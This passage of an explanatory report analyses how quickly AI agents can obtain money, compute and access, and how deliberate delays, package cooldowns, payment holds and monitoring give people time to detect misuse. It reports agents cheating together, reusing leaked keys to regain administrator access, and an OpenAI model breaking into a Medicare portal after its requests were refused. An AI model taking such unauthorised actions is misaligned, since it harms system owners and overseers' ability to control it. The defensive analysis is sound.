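Programs can act for an agent much faster, as when 15 systems ran the harmful package within an hour. At least one was a scanner that routinely installs packages to check them. Nothing stops a harmful package from running on such a system if it treats everything from a familiar source as safe to install. However, the agent has little control over which systems respond, and the registry's security software removed the package.

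Other agents were the most responsive helpers. The Hugging Face message board began with one stuck agent's request for ideas, and three hours later it had 53 agents and 1,188 messages, according to Wijk and colleagues. By contrast, the AI Village agents got 39 survey responses from people in two weeks. The two cases aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI's agents had similar tasks and a common interest in cheating, and OpenAI had trained their model to work with other agents. But the message board shows how quickly an agent can get answers when the recipients run continuously and share its goal.

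Help from other agents also removed a limit on how long one agent could work. About ten hours after the board opened, its founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and handed over its notes. The second agent then assigned work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to the second agent.

These agents also made each other wait. They used words such as "hold" and "veto" to stop others from interfering with shared work, and some waited for a coordinator's permission before continuing. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted that an action was within its task. Another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. One agent complained that another's activity was blocking its queue and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

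Help of this kind is fast but fragile, because the helpers share weaknesses. They ran on the same company's machines, so many could stop at once. They also shared a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score them, and a mistake shared by five hundred agents can cause a lot of unnecessary work.

### Where waiting matters most

Lawful routes mostly take longest when somebody new has to take a risk for the agent. A bank may accept a criminal as a customer, a supplier may not get paid, and a finance director may have to explain a bad contract. Larger sums and longer commitments raise the possible loss, so more people want to review the request before agreeing. Waiting therefore matters most for an agent that wants to acquire something lawfully, in large amounts and for a long time. An agent using access that somebody has already granted is least affected, because that person accepted the risk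 earlier, perhaps without considering every use. Unauthorised entry also avoids the wait, because the owner, who bears the risk, is never asked.

Some small, lawful steps still take a long time because a rule imposes a wait. Google's two-week app test and the four-week registration period for Finnish cafés apply however little money is at stake. Small purchases are therefore quick only where no such rule applies.

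Large purchases can also be quick under a general agreement the company has already signed. As with other standing access, the reviews took place before the agent placed its order. The limits written into an agent's accounts and contracts are therefore a better guide to what it can obtain than the size of its company's usual purchases.

Stolen access is a harder case for the argument because it can outlive the agent that obtained it, for as long as nobody finds and cancels the keys. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in the company's software store, and used them to regain administrator access there without fresh approval. Stolen access is still less dependable than a contract. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, which suggests that such access is quick to get and quick to lose. When Hugging Face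 cancelled their access, one agent mistook the error message for a sign of an overloaded server and decided to wait until it recovered.

Even standing access can involve waiting if the operator requires it. The two-person rule for model weights, for example, makes even a trusted employee wait for a colleague. Operators can add more checks by letting credentials expire, keeping budgets small or requiring a second person for unusual actions. These checks also delay agents that are doing what their owners want, which is why operators have been removing permission prompts.

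To survive on its own, an agent would need a model to run, machines to run it on, and either money for the machines or a steady supply of stolen ones. The quick routes can provide each of these for a while. To hold all of them for months, the agent would have to keep finding new machines and keys, or build the paid, identified relationships that take longest to establish.

The table compares the routes, with spending, large clusters, and programs and other agents on separate lines because their waits differ so much.

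| Route | Main gates | Type of gate | Waiting share | Substitute and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money lawfully | Payment account, customer, acceptance, payment | Any-of for customers and payment companies; all-of within an account check | 86% to 99.5% in the examples | Consumers who pay at once; smaller sales |
| Spending an existing budget | Approval above the limit | One approver, or all-of for large sums | Near zero below the limit | Cheaper purchases; less capacity |
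| Renting a small machine | Identity and payment checks | Any-of across providers; all-of within one | Zero to 83% for a ten-hour job | The operator's existing account; spending is visible to the operator |
| Renting a large cluster | Internal reviews, contract, available machines | All-of | More than five weeks before use in the example | Several small rentals; suits only work that divides |
| Using the developer's or operator's systems | None within permissions; two people for model weights at some developers | All-of for weights | Near zero within permissions | A model with public weights; possibly weaker |
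| Breaking into other systems | Technical defences, but no application | Any-of | Near zero in the Hugging Face attack | Another weak system; risk of discovery and sudden loss |
| Getting people to act | Attention, consent and sometimes payment | Any-of, unless one person must decide | 99% in the example | Paid helpers; expense and a record |
| Using programs or other agents | Often none | Any-of | Near zero to a few minutes per request | Another program or agent; shared errors and shutdowns |

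## What delay does for the people watching

A wait can protect people even if the agent's request is eventually approved, because it gives them time to notice that something is wrong. Suppose the shop owner's agent applies for a loan in the shop's name against her wishes. If the lender takes a week to decide, she has that week to come across the application and ring the lender, but if it pays out in five minutes, she can only try to get the money back.

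### A simple model of detection

The simplest model assumes that on each day of the wait, people are equally likely to discover what the agent is doing if they have not discovered it already. If the detection rate is $\lambda$ per day and the wait lasts $T$ days, the probability of discovery during the wait is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

where $e^{-\lambda T}$ is the chance that nobody notices. At a rate of 0.05 a day, a one-day wait gives about a 5% chance of discovery, a week about 30%, and 30 days about 78%. Each extra day helps less than the one before. The first adds 4.9 percentage points and the thirtieth adds 1.1.

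Doubling the detection rate has the same effect as doubling the wait, and it doesn't make lawful applicants wait longer. Discovery also has to come early enough for somebody to act. If the shop owner needs two days to reach the person who can cancel the loan, a two-day wait doesn't protect her, and a week's wait gives her a 22% chance of stopping the loan instead of 30%.

If nobody is looking, $\lambda$ is zero and so is $P$, however long the wait. The model also fails if the agent's activity looks ordinary. Suppose half of all misbehaving agents do things that stand out, and people discover those agents at a rate of 0.1 a day, while the other half look like any other customer and go undiscovered. The average rate starts at 0.05, but after 30 days people have found only about 48% of the agents, and waiting longer can't raise that above 50%.

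Some delays reveal little to the people watching. While an agent's application waits in a bank's queue, the bank can examine the form but not how the agent would use the account. The agent may also use the time to look for another way to get access, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did when a dataset was closed to them.

### Waiting before installing new software

Software developers have begun to add waits on purpose. Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as npm. An attacker who takes over a package author's account can publish a harmful version, and automatic update tools may fetch it within minutes. A cooldown makes these tools ignore a new version until it has been public for a set number of days.

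In September 2025, an attacker tricked one npm author into giving up login details and published harmful versions of more than a dozen packages, which together had over two billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the code redirected cryptocurrency payments, and the harmful versions stayed online for about two hours. People responded quickly, but an update tool still had plenty of time to pick them up.

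GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits at least three days by default before proposing a new version. The wait doesn't apply to security updates, and users can change it or opt out (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

In the best-known test of the idea, developer William Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. In eight of them, someone caught the harmful version in less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked them. A 14-day cooldown would have blocked all but one of the ten. Woodruff concluded that cooldowns could reduce exposure by 80–90% (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*).

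Ten attacks are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share from 44% to 97%. The sample also leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered, which are the ones a short wait is least likely to stop. GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived harmful versions, but the review has the same bias towards attacks that somebody caught.

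A cooldown can miss attacks like the 2024 backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression tool. The attacker had spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust, and the harmful code was public for five weeks before someone investigated why a system was running slowly. The blog post *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) also argues that Woodruff's figures describe attackers who expected their targets to update quickly. If waiting became normal, attackers could adapt, for example by registering a security flaw in the previous version so that users treat the harmful one as an urgent fix and skip the wait.

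Cooldowns might also stop working if everyone used them, since nobody would install a harmful version early and notice the problem. Woodruff replied that security companies make money by finding harmful packages quickly, and that some users will always install new versions at once. The security companies matter more, because scanners can examine a package without anybody installing it. But Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* cautions that scanners detect a harmful package only if they have rules for its particular signs. For a new kind of attack, the detection rate may be much lower than Woodruff's sample suggests.

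Cal Paterson objects that cooldowns leave other people to be attacked first. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, he proposes an upload queue instead, in which the registry holds each new version before distributing it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" distribution. A registry could also notify a package's maintainers when a release joins the queue. This would raise the detection rate, because a maintainer who had not made the release would know immediately that something was wrong. Woodruff agreed that upload queues would be better, but thought it would be hard to take instant distribution away from developers who are used to it.

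Few projects chose to delay updates before GitHub made it the default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot and found that 135 (9%) adopted a delay in about ten months. Of the projects that kept a general delay, 64.3% set it to seven days. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checking tool. The study measured adoption, so it doesn't show how many attacks the delays stopped.

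A cooldown also restricts coding agents that can update packages without asking. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an agent that decided to update the packages in an experimental project, and downloaded and ran a harmful version of LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to language models. The project was outside the company's monitoring, and the infection was noticed only because of an unusual load on the system. If the project's settings had included a one-week cooldown, the agent would have selected the newest version that was at least a week old.

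### Holds on payments and new devices

Banks face a similar problem, because a payment that takes seconds may be impossible to recover. In the United Kingdom, a bank normally has to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let it wait until the end of the fourth business day, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police.

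Singapore imposes a wait earlier in the process. When someone activates a digital security token, which approves transactions from a phone, the bank must alert the customer immediately and block high-risk actions, such as adding payees and raising transfer limits, for 12 hours. If a thief activates a token at 11 p.m., the real customer can read the alert at breakfast and call the bank before the block ends at 11 a.m. Without the alert, the customer would probably not learn of the activation during those 12 hours.

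It is hard to tell how much fraud these waits prevent because they were introduced alongside other safeguards. In 2022, Singapore's banks introduced the 12-hour wait and also removed clickable links from their emails and texts to customers. The British rule took effect in the same month as a requirement to refund many victims of payment fraud, which gave banks another reason to stop suspicious payments.

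An agent that already has a customer's phone and security token would not face the delay for new devices, but the bank could still hold its payments. If the agent pays only suppliers the customer has paid before, the bank may have no reason to hold them. These waits mainly protect against sudden changes in how a customer uses an account.

### The Medicare breach

The people who must stop an agent can be slow too. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. When it could not find the answer, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

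IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI had not authorised any of this and found the breach only after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review earlier training and testing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released.

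| Interval | Length | Cause of the delay |
|---|---:|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nobody had reviewed the model's activity |
| Internal record to email to the agency on 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI had not told the agency |
| Email to first reading | 35.5 hours | Staff had not seen it in the public inbox |
| Email to confirmation of the flaw | Five days | Checking, with a weekend in between |
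| Email to the Prime Minister's office being informed | Nine days | Checking and internal reporting |

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. Australian time to an address for security tips from the public. The agency's security team saw it the next afternoon during a "daily sweep" of the inbox. Reading it sooner would have saved at most a day and a half, whereas OpenAI had taken almost two months to discover the breach and another month to report it.

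Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent got around the blocks. Those refusals were warning signs that could have triggered an automatic alert to someone at the agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

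OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. But OpenAI first told the agency by email that there was no evidence of access to credentials, then listed credentials among the material the model had retrieved in a later statement reported by IT-Online. If those credentials still worked, the agency needed to know quickly so it could replace them.

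Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI now promises immediate notice and regular updates. It also claims that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. Such an alert during the training run would have removed the longest delay in the table.

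### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, Google's security investigation business, measures dwell time, which is the number of days an intruder is inside a system before being detected. In the cases it investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 122 days for both espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers.

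If the detection rate is constant, a median of 14 days corresponds to a rate of about 0.05 a day, as in the model above, and a median of 122 days to 0.0057 a day. At the lower rate, defenders have a 16% chance of discovering the intruder during a 30-day wait, instead of 78%. A wait long enough to expose a careless criminal may therefore do little against an intruder who is trying to stay hidden.

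These figures come from intrusions that were eventually found and were serious enough for Mandiant to investigate. Some intruders had stayed for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly delete their activity logs after 90 days, so the record of how an intruder got in may be gone by the time they start looking.

Organisations first detected the activity themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. In most of the others, they presumably relied on an outsider to tell them, as Services Australia did, so the time the outsider took to report added to the delay.

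Meanwhile, criminals have shortened one of their own delays. Some groups specialise in breaking in and hand over access to another group, which may steal data or demand a ransom. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in. An analyst who reads an alert after half an hour would usually have been in time in 2022 but would now be too late. Mandiant does not consider AI the direct cause of the 2025 breaches, so defenders already faced this problem before agents became a large part of it.

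Repairs take longer still. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) examines 46,536 cases from a large registry of Java packages in which a fix was already available to projects using a vulnerable package. The projects took a median of 151 days to adopt it. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) finds that most of the delay occurs before anyone opens a request to make the change. Tools that open the request automatically are associated with shorter delays, but few projects use them. Mandiant estimates that attackers start exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its fix is released.

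An agent that needs no approval benefits from all of these delays. At a detection rate of 0.05 a day, defenders would have less than a 3% chance of noticing anything in 13 hours, and the agents needed less time than that to spread through Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face reacted much faster than that rate implies, but too late to protect its credentials and code.

### What deliberate delay costs

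Lawful users have to wait too, and they usually outnumber the people or agents the wait is meant to catch. A bank might handle a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Suppose its software flags 90 of these, along with 0.1% of the genuine payments, which is about 1,000. If the bank holds every flagged payment, about 92% of the payments it delays are genuine. Some of the customers who made them may miss a rent deadline or lose a house purchase.

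Reviewing those payments at five minutes each would take about 91 hours of staff time a day. With only 45 hours available, the bank would have to let the queue grow or cut each review to two and a half minutes. Reviewers under that pressure may approve payments without really examining them, much as the testers in Anthropic's experiment became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. If they do, the bank's review adds little protection, though the customer can still discover the fraud during the hold.

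For software packages, the main drawback of delay is that improvements and fixes arrive later. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, argues that most developers have little reason to want a version less than a week old. Semgrep uses one-week cooldowns itself, but it exempts its internal packages, since making colleagues wait a week for each other's changes would be frustrating, and lets developers exempt urgent fixes. These exceptions make the wait tolerable, but an attacker who can make a harmful version look urgent may get it past the cooldown.

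Waits can also add up. A reader of Brockmeier's article described needing a new feature that required changes to three or four packages, each dependent on the previous one. An agent could write four such changes in an afternoon, but if an upload queue held each release for three days and the developer could publish each package only after the previous one came out, releasing all four would take 12 days.

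Customers may move to a provider that makes them wait less. The British rule permits banks to hold suspicious payments but does not require it, so a bank that often holds payments may lose impatient customers to one that rarely does. An agent looking for the quickest route would also prefer the faster bank. A rule that binds every provider removes this competition, but it also delays customers who pose no risk. Changing banks is a nuisance, so it is unclear how many people would switch.

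### Automatic checks and human judgement

Automatic checks are most useful where people would be too late. Nobody can read an alert, investigate it and cut off an intruder in 22 seconds, but software can block a login or stop a process almost immediately. Software also works at four in the morning, about the time the model broke into the Medicare portal. It does not tire, which may be part of why Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers refused.

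People are more useful when the problem is unfamiliar or when the answer depends on what somebody wanted. Someone discovered the XZ backdoor by investigating why a system was slow, although no rule had flagged the package as harmful. Software can alert the shop owner to a loan application, but only she knows whether she wanted the loan, so cancelling the application automatically would be a guess. A mistaken automatic block could also cut off a hospital's supplier or freeze someone's wages, and the person affected needs somebody who can correct it.

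Software can impose a short hold immediately and let a person decide whether to lift it. Andrew Nesbitt's survey of package tools, *package managers need to cool down* (2026), cites a proposal for a standard cooldown setting that would bring responses to automated attacks "back into the realm of human intervention". OpenAI describes a similar division of work in its new monitoring, in which software detects suspicious activity and calls a person.

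Such a system still needs a rule for when the person doesn't answer. If the hold expires and the action goes ahead, lawful users face only a limited delay, but an agent can get a harmful action through by waiting for a busy weekend. If the action stays blocked until someone answers, waiting doesn't help the agent, but lawful users can be held up indefinitely. Blocking makes more sense for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as sending a company's savings to a new payee. Letting the hold expire is usually reasonable for a routine software update, because the developer can return to the previous version if the update causes trouble. Any credentials stolen by a harmful version would still need to be replaced.
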